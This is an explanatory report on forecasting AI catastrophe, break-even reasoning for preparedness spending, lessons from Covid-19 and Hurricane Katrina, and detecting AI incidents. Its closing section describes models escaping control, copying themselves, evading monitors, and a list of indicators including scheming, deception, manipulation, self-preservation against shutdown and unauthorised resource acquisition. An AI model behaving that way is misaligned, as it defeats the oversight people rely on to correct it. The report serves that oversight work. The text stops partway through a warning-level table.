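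That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck in how the questions turn out far outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. A test of only rare events needs far fewer. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that none of them happens. So researchers can detect a general habit of treating one-in-a-million risks as 1 per cent risks, although separating one in a million from one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 events. But they still cannot show that somebody who judges rare floods and coups well also judges the risk of extinction from AI well, so that part of the argument holds.

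Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the forecasts are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately omit reasons the forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, not evidence about the risk. It also doesn't support their further claim that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. One reader replied that if policies should help even when the risk is negligible, they should also help when it is high.

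### Why forecast anyway?

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who refuse to use numbers still act on beliefs about likelihood, but express them in words such as "negligible" or "very unlikely", which different readers interpret very differently. If two people give numbers, they can at least see whether they disagree and by how much.

Stating probabilities also limits how far people can consistently change their minds later. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid before then at 1 per cent. A more worried colleague puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and the chance of the attack at 80 per cent. If the attack happens, the sceptic can consistently raise the estimate of catastrophe to at most 1 per cent, a hundredfold increase. The colleague can raise it to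 at most 12.5 per cent, because the colleague already expected the attack. People can score the forecast of the attack within a few years, even though they can never score a forecast of extinction.

Group forecasts can also give early warning. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, when some commentators were still predicting that it would not happen. But these forecasters could draw on many earlier wars and fresh news every day, and they soon learned whether they were right, advantages that forecasters of AI extinction lack.

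The two sides partly agree. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects when the outcome is clearly defined, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on such questions. They mainly object to using that record to justify a probability of extinction.

### Records on AI progress

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*. Participants had badly underestimated AI's progress. On four questions about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. One of the four was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters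 had thought 2.3 per cent likely.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups had expected too much from green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Typical individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who must rely on the tournament should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to those of the AI experts, but they don't establish that the experts' estimates should be preferred. People with accurate short-term forecasts were about as worried about catastrophe as people with inaccurate ones.

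Most later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat more accurate, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

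Todd chose which forecasts to review and included some of his own, so they are not a random sample. Still, most of the errors are in the same direction as those in the tournament. An official planning around expert forecasts of AI capabilities should probably allow for those capabilities to arrive sooner than predicted.

It doesn't follow that catastrophe is much more likely than forecasters think. Suppose one person sees a 25 per cent chance that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will exist by 2040, and a 1 per cent chance that a catastrophe would follow. That person's combined estimate is 0.25 per cent, and it rises fourfold, to 1 per cent, if the AI arrives. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that a catastrophe would follow will still disagree by a factor of fifty, and a record of predicting test scores cannot show which of them is right. Similarly, the tournament participants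 most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so they disagreed largely about what would happen once powerful AI existed.

Todd underestimated AI's abilities in mathematics and programming, but correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. His record shows that AI progress and its effects are only loosely connected. A forecaster could be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether attackers would use it, whether defences would hold or whether a system would turn against its operators.

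AI forecasters may eventually help. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question in a Metaculus contest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody yet knows how well the AI systems' skill carries over to less ordinary questions, Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Such systems could easily answer the thousands of questions about rare events that a proper test of calibration requires, but they would have no more past AI catastrophes to learn from than people do.

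### What 272 experts thought in 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent set of estimates for separate AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

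The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both fell to about 12 per cent, but every risk stayed above 5 per cent.

These figures are far higher than the tournament's estimates for 2030, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but the tournament defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths. The Delphi threshold was either $100 billion in damage or a million deaths, which works out at $100,000 a life. It is much easier to reach through financial damage than through deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already seemed to cause more damage than that every year. Someone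 could therefore expect a financial catastrophe from AI-assisted hacking and still think an attack that killed a million people very unlikely.

The 24 figures cannot simply be combined into an overall probability, because the categories overlap and the same event could count under several of them. Giving 18 separate risks an independent 10 per cent chance each would produce an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but that calculation ignores the overlap. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability, and they present the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. They warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that the panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

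The study does address one weakness of a single extinction forecast, which a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. AI is dangerous only because of what people do with it, so every forecast includes a guess about how people will respond. A forecaster may give a low figure because governments seem likely to take precautions, and it would be a mistake to cite that figure as a reason not to take them. The study asked for one estimate with new safeguards and another without them, and a government deciding on safeguards needs to know the difference between the two. But the study described the safeguards in a single sentence, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

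### A likelihood rule in practice

The UK government's system for ranking emergencies requires officials to estimate how likely each one is. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of the government's National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 95 risks, which officials score from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They judge the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, but use only two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks because these threats change faster. The five-year period would presumably apply to an AI system that escaped control by accident, and the two-year period to a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen.

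Mengesha and colleagues reported a minimum likelihood of one in 100,000 a year. The guide gives no minimum, and its lowest band covers everything below 0.2 per cent. A low score does not by itself exclude a risk, since the register includes a national power failure that officials consider unlikely but catastrophic. However, planners have to judge what is too unlikely before any scoring begins. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance that the "reasonable worst-case scenario" will happen at least once in the period. Planners choose this scenario by taking the worst plausible version of a risk after leaving out "highly unlikely extremes". An AI takeover could easily be excluded at that stage.

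The score would also depend heavily on which estimate was used. Spread evenly over the years, the AI experts' median of 3 per cent by 2100 comes to just under 0.2 per cent in any five-year period, and the superforecasters' median to about 0.02 per cent. Both fall in the lowest band, even though the first is eight times the second. The Delphi panel's 21.5 per cent would put dangerous capabilities in the second-highest band, from 5 to 25 per cent, alongside a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. Much of this gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe, so officials would need to agree on which event they meant before debating its probability.

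In practice, the UK government avoids the problem by treating AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, as climate change does. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such challenges using a separate method. Officials responsible for an acute risk, such as a cyberattack, must also show how AI could make it worse. This approach suits a slow increase in fraud or a growing dependence on a few suppliers much better than a sudden loss of control over AI, which would be an emergency in its own right. A parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* refers to a separate departmental AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. But the National Risk Register, which emergency services and businesses use for planning, presents AI mainly as something that makes other threats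 worse.

In the same register, the UK government says it cannot perfectly foresee how risks will unfold, so it also maintains stockpiles and expert teams for consequences that many emergencies share.

### The break-even probability

Preparing for shared consequences reduces the need for a forecast, but money spent on preparation is money that a government cannot spend elsewhere. A simple calculation shows how likely a catastrophe has to be for a measure to pay for itself. The break-even probability is

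*p* = cost ÷ (damage × share of damage avoided)

where the cost and the probability are both for one year. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage and a response programme would avert 10 per cent of it, or $100 billion. If the programme costs $1 billion a year, it pays when the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 1 per cent. If it costs $50 million, it pays above 0.05 per cent. Nobody has to estimate the actual probability, only whether it is above or below that line. Robust decision making relies on a similar step when it asks how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the choice.

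The table shows what this means for two officials, one who puts the yearly chance at 0.02 per cent and one who puts it at 2 per cent. Each programme would avert $100 billion in losses.

| Yearly cost | Break-even probability | Official at 0.02% | Official at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.01% | Buy | Buy |
| $50 million | 0.05% | Do not buy | Buy |
| $1 billion | 1% | Do not buy | Buy |
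| $5 billion | 5% | Do not buy | Do not buy |

The two officials agree about any programme that costs less than $20 million or more than $2 billion, and disagree about those in between. Two other officials, with estimates of 0.1 and 10 per cent, are just as far apart but would both fund the $50 million programme. Whether people agree on a programme depends less on how far apart their estimates are than on whether the break-even point falls between them.

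A programme's other benefits can lower its break-even probability. If the $1 billion programme also saved $600 million a year in floods and ordinary cyberattacks, preparation for AI would have to justify only the remaining $400 million, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.4 per cent. If the other savings came to more than $1 billion, the programme would be worth buying even if an AI catastrophe were impossible. This is the only case in which the decision doesn't depend on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar, since they want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Applied strictly, their test would rule out a cheap measure that only helps against AI, such as an agreement with data centres to cut off a runaway model, even if most people thought the risk was well above the measure's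 break-even point.

Side effects raise the break-even probability. Suppose the power to cut off data centres costs $50 million a year to maintain, and officials expect false alarms to cost businesses another $200 million a year on average. At a total of $250 million a year, the power is worth its cost only if the annual probability of a catastrophe is above 0.25 per cent. The smallpox vaccination programme needed an estimate of the threat because the vaccine had side effects. A list of emergency telephone numbers has almost none, so it can be justified without an estimate.

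When the budget is fixed, a measure that passes its own test may still be worse than another. Suppose the government can afford either the $1 billion AI programme or a pandemic programme at the same price. A pandemic has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the pandemic programme would avert a fifth of it, for an expected saving of $4 billion a year. The AI programme is then the better choice only if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is above 4 per cent, not 1 per cent. Preparedness still requires this comparison between different dangers. Choosing between two responses to the same AI catastrophe is easier, because if they cost the same, the one that averts more damage is better whatever the probability.

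The calculation is least helpful for extinction. If a government valued the loss at $1 quadrillion, a thousand times the earlier figure, the $1 billion programme would break even at a yearly probability of one in 100,000, provided it still averted a tenth of the damage. A large enough value would justify almost any measure against almost any imagined danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. But a response team that could avert a tenth of the losses from a cyberattack might do almost nothing against a system capable of killing everyone. If the programme averted only one ten-thousandth of the damage, the break-even probability would return to 1 per cent.

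## Has preparedness worked in pandemics and disasters?

The break-even calculation depends on the share of the damage that a response programme would avert. Nobody has measured this share for AI, so people who recommend preparedness rely on evidence from pandemics and natural disasters, where governments planned for years and then had to use their plans.

Covid-19 was an unusually good test of preparedness because a ranking of countries by preparedness already existed. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, published the first Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure.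 The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second.

### Better-prepared countries seemed to do worse

*Should policy makers trust composite indices* (2021) points out that by June 2020 the United States and the United Kingdom, the two top-ranked countries in the Global Health Security Index, were among the worst hit, while New Zealand and Vietnam were doing better than their scores implied. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score...*, found that high scores were not associated with faster detection or fewer deaths. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached a similar conclusion for the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

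Later reviewers found the same pattern across the literature. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19*, wrote that the index had failed its first real test in most published attempts to check it. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19...*, counted 12 studies of deaths. Seven found that higher scores went with more deaths, three found no association and three found fewer deaths. (The total is 13 because one study found more deaths early in the pandemic and fewer later.)

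Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, shows that the measured link between preparedness and Covid-19 deaths depends on the date of the study. In the larger EU countries and the UK, the correlation between a country's preparedness score and its death rate was +0.52 early in the pandemic (on a scale from −1 to +1), meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The virus probably reached busy, well-connected countries first, so the early death rates partly reflected where it had arrived.

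### How the corrections change the sign

Reported deaths are a poor measure even after the virus has had time to reach every country. Countries with few laboratories record fewer of their Covid-19 deaths, and countries with young populations have fewer people whom the virus is likely to kill. Both kinds of country tend to be poor and have low preparedness scores, so comparing reported deaths makes low preparedness look less dangerous than it is.

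Researchers correct for missed deaths by using excess deaths, the number of people who died from any cause minus the number expected in a normal year. They correct for age by dividing a country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the same rate as in a reference country. A ratio above 1 means the country did worse than the reference country after allowing for age.

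In an invented example, two countries have 10 million people each. In one, the reference country, Covid-19 killed 1 per cent of people aged 65 and over and 0.05 per cent of everyone else.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 and over | 2 million | 0.4 million |
| People under 65 | 8 million | 9.6 million |
| Reported Covid-19 deaths | 18,000 | 1,760 |
| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 17,600 |
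| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 24,000 | 8,800 |
| Excess deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.75 | 2.0 |

The younger country seems to have done ten times better when judged by reported deaths. But the two countries are almost level on excess deaths, and the younger one did far worse after accounting for age.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) applied both corrections to 183 countries, using the United States as the reference. With excess deaths alone, the correlation with the index was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After the correction for age, it was −0.39. When national income was also taken into account, a country that scored five points higher had a ratio 0.21 lower on average. The 2019 edition of the index gave nearly the same results as the 2021 edition, so preparations made during the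 pandemic do not explain the finding.

However, whether preparedness appears to have helped depends on how modellers estimate unrecorded deaths. Many countries in Africa and Asia do not reliably register deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the association vanished. For countries scoring below 40, the IHME figures were generally two to three times those of the World Health Organization. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sets rely too heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, since studies of bodies in Zambia found about ten times as many Covid-19 deaths as officials had reported.

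Several members of the team also had a stake in the result. Three worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Jennifer Nuzzo, the senior author, had helped lead the index. The team thanked the index's staff in the paper but declared no competing interests. To its credit, the team published the results that undercut its conclusion.

### Islands, wealth and trust

Islands distort the comparison as well. They scored slightly lower on average than other jurisdictions (35 against 39), but had about 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, against 155 elsewhere. Many of them could close their borders and keep the virus out. The correlation between the index and age-adjusted excess deaths was −0.53 among 145 jurisdictions that are not islands, but there was no clear relationship among 49 islands. Outside the islands, five extra points were associated with about 27 fewer deaths per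 100,000 after allowing for income. Countries even score higher on the index if they have not restricted trade or travel because of disease, although closed borders seem to have saved many lives. The excess-death figures come from a project that IHME also leads, so they do not settle the argument about unrecorded deaths.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) avoided most of the modelling by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. It estimated normal mortality from the trend before the pandemic. Across all 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was weaker and not statistically significant in most years.

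Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and lost fewer people, so comparing all 59 countries may largely mean comparing rich countries with poorer ones. A rich country has more nurses, better housing and a government that can pay people to stay at home, regardless of its pandemic plan. But dividing the 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, with similar scores, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Jang and colleagues, who are based in South Korea and disclosed no relevant interests, conclude that the index indicates a country's general strength better than it predicts deaths among similar countries.

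The parts of the index that best predict deaths support this reading. In the 183-country study, the risk environment had the strongest correlation with the age-adjusted ratio (−0.59) of any category, and it was the only category whose association held under all three sets of death estimates. The score for running an emergency operations centre had a correlation of only −0.03. Effective government seems to have mattered more than the systems that emergency planners usually mean by preparedness. Early detection is a partial exception, because Jang and colleagues found that it was associated with lower mortality in 2021.

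Trust may be part of the explanation. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after adjusting for factors such as age. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The group estimated that if the link was causal, raising trust between people everywhere to Denmark's level might have cut infections worldwide by about 40 per cent. It is far from certain that the link is causal, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways, but a plan that tells people to stay at home clearly depends on their doing so.

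The United States had the highest score in the world, but ranked only 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted excess deaths and 30th on risk environment. Ledesma and colleagues point to conflicting state policies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. They describe the index as an inventory of plans and resources that was never meant to predict how a government would behave in a crisis. That is a fair defence of the index, but it also means that a high score is only limited evidence that a country is safe.

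### Planning for the wrong disease

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's official inquiry, concludes that the UK, despite its high ranking, "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The UK's 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for new infectious diseases: an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people, and an outbreak of some other disease that killed 200, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Officials had no scenario for a disease other than influenza that spread through the whole population, as Covid-19 did.

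The gap affected what the government built. For dangerous airborne diseases other than influenza, England had four specialist centres with two beds each, and contact tracers could follow a few hundred people. Under the 2011 national influenza strategy, planners assumed the virus would spread almost whatever anyone did, so they concentrated on treating the sick and managing the dead. They aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Officials thought the strategy could be adapted to other diseases, under the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". When Covid-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned it and improvised a lockdown.

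Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that accepting the spread of the disease was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza. Hancock had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, but Hallett also criticises the failure to consider prevention. The government decided how many deaths it should be able to manage before it seriously considered how to prevent them. This is evidence that planning to cope with a disaster can displace efforts to stop it.

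Hallett wants planners to use many scenarios for each danger and to give less weight to likelihood. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, replied that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than the unit had. Both have a point. Abroad, coronaviruses had already caused outbreaks of two severe respiratory diseases, SARS and MERS, so one more scenario would have covered an obvious possibility. But each new scenario takes up the time of the same few planners, and a shortage of staff was one reason the UK had not finished preparing for influenza.

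### Gaps that officials found and left open

Some officials had already rehearsed something close to the missing scenario. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS in England, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing on what South Korea had done and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but not the briefing or the quarantine plan.

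South Korea, by contrast, built up a network of public and private laboratories and added isolation beds after MERS. In January 2020 it quickly detected its first Covid-19 cases and expanded testing. Taiwan had prepared similarly after SARS. These are only two countries, and both had other advantages, but they are better evidence that preparedness works than the index scores are, because we can see which preparations helped and how.

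Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days. They rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when it was too late to practise stopping the spread. The exercise still found that the UK could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it produced 22 detailed lessons. Work on 14 of them was incomplete in June 2020.

Hallett gives several reasons. The board in charge of the work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, largely because officials were busy preparing for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. Reports used vague language that hid unfinished tasks, and experienced staff moved on. The organisation that represents local councils did not learn about Exercise Alice until 2022. Exercises since 2003 had revealed similar problems with testing, protective equipment and hospital capacity, so each new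 one mostly repeated the findings of the last.

Ministers told the inquiry that the Brexit planning had helped in the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the response and understood its medical supply chains better. They had reasons to describe the diversion favourably. Still, their account fits what supporters of all-hazards planning would expect, since the staff were useful in an emergency they had not been hired for.

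Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of every exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will do what. The UK has since run Exercise Pegasus, whose three main days fell in September and October 2025. According to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), participants dealt with a new enterovirus that originated on a fictional island, from the first cases to widespread infection. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 strategy in March 2026, drew on early findings but promised the full report only for winter 2026, about a year after the main exercise days. A recovery phase was still to come, so the government could argue that the exercise had not ended. The delay still leaves other organisations waiting for the lessons, as they did after Alice.

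### A hurricane that officials had rehearsed

Choosing the right scenario does not guarantee a good response either. In July 2004 about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Louisiana for an exercise called Hurricane Pam. They rehearsed the response to a slow, powerful storm that pushed water over the levees of New Orleans, flooded the city and stranded huge numbers of people. The exercise's computer model predicted more than 60,000 deaths. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 per cent of the city. Well over a thousand people died, and tens of thousands waited for days in the Superdome, in the convention centre and on roofs, often without enough food or water.

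Officials had used the Hurricane Pam exercise to draft plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, but many were unfinished when Katrina arrived. FEMA had postponed follow-up meetings for lack of money. A US Senate inquiry later found that Louisiana's transport department had accepted responsibility for arranging evacuation transport but had done nothing to prepare. The exercise had correctly shown that buses would be needed, but nobody had signed contracts with bus companies or found enough drivers.

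The evacuation by car went much better. More than a million people left the region before the storm, partly because officials had redesigned the traffic plan within a year of the terrible congestion during Hurricane Ivan in 2004. The difference between the cars and the buses had little to do with foresight, since officials had expected both problems but had finished preparing only for the traffic.

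Pam and Cygnus failed in much the same way, although Pam's scenario was nearly right and Cygnus's was wrong. A better forecast would have helped the UK decide what to build, but would not have made the country build it.

### Do exercises improve real responses?

Researchers know little about whether preparedness has worked in pandemics and disasters. In 2004 Edbert Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how hospitals train staff for events with many casualties, most of them about drills. The drills seemed to familiarise staff with procedures and reveal problems, but most of the studies had serious flaws, and the evidence was too limited for firm conclusions about effectiveness. A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues covered a broader range of health emergency exercises. Participants commonly reported better knowledge and more confidence, but few studies followed them into a real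 emergency.

Confidence is a weak measure of success. If 90 per cent of a hospital's staff feel better prepared after a drill, patients benefit only if the staff also treat them faster or make fewer mistakes. Confidence can also do harm by making officials complacent. Hancock told the inquiry he was reassured to hear about Cygnus and the board set up to follow it, because a structure existed to deal with the problems, but the board was about to stop meeting for a year.

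A stronger study would measure how long a team takes to complete a set task, such as tracing 500 contacts, before an exercise and again six months later. It would also check how many of the agreed repairs were complete. Comparing performance in real emergencies is harder, because such emergencies are rare and organisations that are already well run tend to hold more exercises. The national figures are inconclusive. Across 183 countries, the index's score for exercising response plans had no clear association with excess deaths, but it was one of the stronger predictors among countries that are not islands.

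So exercises are good at finding gaps, but there is little evidence that they close them. Hallett still recommends a large pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge the planners. That seems reasonable given how much Alice and Cygnus revealed, but only if somebody has the money and authority to act on the results.

### Biased scenarios and fantasy documents

The US National Planning Scenarios had almost the opposite bias to the UK's, with 12 of the 15 concerning terrorism. Officials drew up the list soon after September 2001, when another attack seemed the most urgent danger. A fire chief who planned from it would have spent far more time on terrorism than on floods. Only one scenario was a major hurricane, the danger that overwhelmed the country in 2005.

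Scenarios also go out of date. The American set dates from the mid-2000s, so its one cyberattack scenario doesn't account for later tools or for hospitals' greater dependence on computers today. The UK had not updated its influenza strategy for more than eight years when Covid-19 arrived, so the strategy lacked the lessons of Ebola, MERS and every exercise after 2011. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested giving such documents an expiry date. Hallett recommends a full review every three years, which would be far too slow for AI.

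Some plans could not have worked even when they were new. The sociologist Lee Clarke called them "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke's examples include American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war, a utility's plan to evacuate part of Long Island after a reactor accident, and the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service.

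Clarke argues that organisations write such plans partly to persuade regulators, the public and themselves that they have a danger under control. Planners often do this by treating an event nobody understands as a larger version of one they understand. For example, they treat evacuating a city before a nuclear attack as a very large hurricane evacuation, although a hurricane does not destroy the places where people seek shelter. Many planners sincerely believe what they write.

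From 2008 to 2019, the UK's risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans from individual health agencies, which did not set out a strategy for the whole country. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Officials had apparently been reassured by the claim for more than a decade without anyone checking it.

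### What carries over to AI

The failure to finish the work would probably carry over most directly to AI. An exercise might reveal that no official can order a cloud company to disconnect a runaway model, but that finding is useful only if a particular person then has to draft the legal power, find the money and report back by a fixed date. Governments are also creating AI strategies and institutions quickly, and could easily count them as progress, much as countries earned credit on the index for having plans.

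AI preparedness probably has a gap like the UK's between 200 deaths and 820,000. One agency might prepare for small incidents, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, while another thinks about human extinction. Neither would necessarily prepare for an AI-assisted attack that shut down a third of the country's hospitals for two weeks. Low public trust in AI companies or in the government would make such an event harder to manage, particularly if officials had to ask people to stop using a service they relied on.

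Other lessons transfer less well to AI. South Korea and Louisiana improved after experiencing a smaller version of the disaster, and both had time to rebuild before the next one. Governments may learn from small AI incidents how to handle larger ones of the same kind, but they might learn little about a system that deliberately avoids its operators' controls. Governments also run or regulate most of the hospitals and laboratories they need in a pandemic, whereas private companies hold the models, the computers and most of the expertise needed in an AI emergency.

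Unlike a virus, human attackers can read a national strategy and plan around it, and a sufficiently capable AI system might do the same. This complicates Hallett's advice to publish the findings of exercises, although that advice already makes an exception for national security. If a government published a detailed list of the AI emergencies it could not handle, it would help hospitals and companies prepare but also show attackers which weaknesses to exploit.

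## Detecting, reporting and escalating an AI incident

South Korea found its first Covid-19 cases quickly because its laboratories were ready to test for the disease, but nobody has an equivalent test for an AI system that is escaping its developer's control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on which abilities could let a model escape control or which warning signs are best. It also found no clear threshold at which such an event should trigger an emergency response.

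An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or nearly does. Companies can handle most incidents themselves. An incident becomes an AI emergency when it needs an urgent response that the developer or operator cannot provide alone. Someone outside the company therefore has to learn of the incident and decide whether it is an emergency.

### Who would notice?

The developer usually has the most information about an AI incident. It has records of what its model does on its own servers, and can notice if the model tries to copy itself or get round a monitor. Somani and colleagues report that detection currently relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring afterwards. But a developer sees little of what happens outside its own servers. Once it publishes a model's weights, other people can run and modify the model unobserved. If thieves steal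 the weights, the developer may discover the theft but not learn how the thieves use them.

Some harms leave no trace in a developer's records. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Pravda, a Russian disinformation network that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Major chatbots have repeated some of its stories as fact. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the campaign, which nothing in the AI companies' systems had revealed.

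Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims, but Somani and colleagues found that this happens only to a limited extent. An evaluator who examines a model before release could also miss a danger that appears only after a customer connects the model to a payment system.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows and has kept quiet. They can't reveal what nobody at the company has noticed.

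Cloud companies see who rents their computers, how the customer pays and how much data moves in and out. They might notice a runaway model renting thousands of chips, but from the outside this could look much like an ordinary customer training a new product. Somani and colleagues want governments to track computing resources. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, points out that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

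Victims often notice the damage first. A hospital knows within minutes that its computers have failed, but may not find out for weeks that an AI system was responsible. The hospital, the cloud company and the developer could each have part of the explanation but no reason to contact the others.

### Indicators and warning levels

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn of attacks from scattered evidence. They list in advance the things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving field hospitals to the border, and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They call a behaviour that would signal danger an "indicator" and documented evidence that it has happened an "indication". Their seven indicators are:

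- Scheming: secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to follow instructions.
- Manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable people.
- Deception: giving people false beliefs by lying or leaving out important facts.
- Self-preservation: acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised acquisition of resources: for example, obtaining passwords or computing power without permission.
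- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation.
- Drift: gradually losing safe behaviour during use.

The study then grades the overall evidence:

| Level | Evidence of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
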